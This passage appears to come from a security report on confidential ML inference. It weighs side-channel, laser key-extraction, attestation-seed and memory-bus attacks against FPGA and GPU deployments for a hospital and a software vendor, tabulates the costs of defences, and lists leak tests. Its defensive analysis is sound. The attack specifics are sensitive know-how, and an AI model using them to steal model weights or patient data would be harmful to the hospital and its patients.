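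These targets are all much smaller than a data-centre GPU, where thousands of simultaneous calculations make the side-channel signal harder to read. A classifier on an FPGA is closer to what researchers have already attacked. The software company is at greater risk than the hospital because its weights stay the same, so an attacker can collect measurements for months.

The company could protect the weights and scans by splitting each value into random shares, as Slalom does. For an input x, a random mask m and weights W, the circuit would compute (x − m)W and mW separately and add the results only in masked form. This doubles the number of multiplications and requires more complicated circuits for the nonlinear functions.

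An attacker can also target the keys. In *Key Extraction Using Thermal Laser Stimulation* (2018), Lohrke, Tajik and colleagues used a laser microscope to read the AES key from the battery-backed memory of a Xilinx UltraScale FPGA. They estimated that developing the attack took less than seven hours. The chip was switched off, so its active countermeasures could not respond. It would be safer to store a "black key", which is encrypted using a physically unclonable function (PUF).

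Some stored keys are vulnerable even without physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack that extracted the seed from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation signing keys. Someone with that seed could sign a report for firmware that the processor is not running. A hospital that rents AMD servers should check which processor generation it gets.

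Published accounts conflict on whether Blackwell GPUs encrypt the memory inside their package. *CloakLM* (2026) states that they do not. If that is right, anyone who managed to probe that memory on a running GPU could read the weights and scans directly, as on the H100.

### What the defences cost

Measured costs are scarce for several common defences, so the table includes some estimates based on figures from the hospital's example.

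| Defence | What it hides | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back a reply until it is complete | The timing of individual tokens | At 30 tokens a second, a 300-token summary appears after 10 seconds |
| Padding every reply to 1,000 tokens | The length of the reply | More than three times the computation if the average is 300 tokens and the padding has to fool the host |
| Constant-time circuits | Which experts or neurons a token uses | Eight times as many experts to run in GPT-OSS-20B |
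| Larger memory chunks | Which small item the circuit needs | With 4-kilobyte chunks, 64 times the data to read for a 64-byte item |
| Noise-generating logic | Small changes in power use | Extra chip area and power, and an attacker with enough measurements can still succeed |
| Exclusive use of a chip or server | Activity from neighbouring customers | Rent for capacity that may sit idle |
| Physical custody | Anything that requires touching the machine | $9,495 for an Alveo V80, plus a server and staff to run it |

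Padding takes little compute if the only concern is an eavesdropper, because the server can send dummy packets after the model has finished. But the host would notice that the GPU had gone idle, so hiding the length from the host requires keeping the GPU busy.

Larger chunks suit lookups in small tables. They would not hide the choice of expert in GPT-OSS-20B, because each expert takes up megabytes.

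### When the attacker owns the data centre

Processor makers treat memory-bus attacks as outside the scope of their products' protections. Intel (2025) notes that it published the limits of its memory encryption in 2021 and does not plan to list WireTap or Battering RAM as vulnerabilities. An optional integrity mode on recent Xeon processors adds some protection against redirected addresses. Intel maintains its position in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) likewise rules out any mitigation. According to Hornetz and colleagues, Intel's threat model also excludes side channels like those TDXRay uses.

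This is a reasonable position for a customer who trusts the people guarding the building. Memory encryption still protects that customer from an intruder who takes over the host remotely and tries to read memory directly. Stronger protection would also limit how much memory could be protected. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped replay protection and adopted deterministic encryption to raise the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has indicated that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

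But the hospital wanted protection from the provider. The provider meets every condition for TEE.fail because it controls the kernel, can open the server and can take as long as it likes. The main threat to the hospital is therefore "out of scope".

Some services now verify that a machine is in a known data centre, or release secrets only to processors on a list. Like TEE Anchor, these checks help against impostors but not against the data centre's owner.

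The hospital could ask an independent company to seal the server and hold the keys to the rack, but it would then have to trust that company. It could also choose an accelerator that properly encrypts and checks external memory. The provider would then have to attack the chip itself instead of a memory socket, which is much harder. This is probably the best security argument for an FPGA over a confidential processor. If even a laboratory attack is a realistic concern, the hospital should keep the hardware in its own building.

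### Tests and signs of failure

A useful leak test compares two groups of measurements that differ only in the secret. Ding and colleagues used a t-test, which divides the difference between the two averages by the uncertainty in that difference, and treated a result above 4.5 as a leak. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 exceeded this threshold when they compared prompts about the common cold with prompts about haemophilia, and 85 did when they compared prompts about liver cancer with prompts about colon cancer.

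The hospital could apply the same test to its classifier. Suppose it runs a black image and a detailed scan 1,000 times each. The average times are 111.00 and 111.05 milliseconds, and individual times typically vary by 0.2 milliseconds. The uncertainty in the difference is about 0.009 milliseconds, so the result is 0.05 ÷ 0.009, or about 5.6. The classifier fails the test, even though the difference is too small for a user to notice. A pass would show only that 1,000 runs of each image revealed no leak, and an attacker might collect more.

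The network and timing tests are cheap enough to repeat after every software update. The last three tests in the table need a specialist laboratory, so the software company or an independent auditor would have to arrange them.

| What the attacker can reach | Test | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Record streamed replies about two different illnesses | A classifier can tell the illnesses apart from packet sizes and timing |
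| Host software | Time the scan classifier on very different images | The average times differ by more than chance |
| Host software | Trace memory accesses while the tokenizer processes known prompts | Particular words produce recognisable patterns |
| Host software | Compare the experts or neurons that different prompts use | The host can observe the choices, and they predict the text |
| Host software | Offer the verifier a genuine GPU report from another machine | The verifier accepts it |
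| Another GPU in the server | Time memory reads while the model writes replies | The delays follow the length of the replies |
| Another circuit on the FPGA, including the shell | Measure the supply voltage while the classifier runs | The readings differ from scan to scan |
| Memory bus | Write the same value twice to one address, then restore old data | The ciphertext repeats, or the chip accepts the old data |
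| The chip | Measure power use and radiation at close range | The measurements help predict scans or weights |
| Key storage | Examine the key memory with a laser microscope, with the power on and off | The laboratory recovers part of a usable key |
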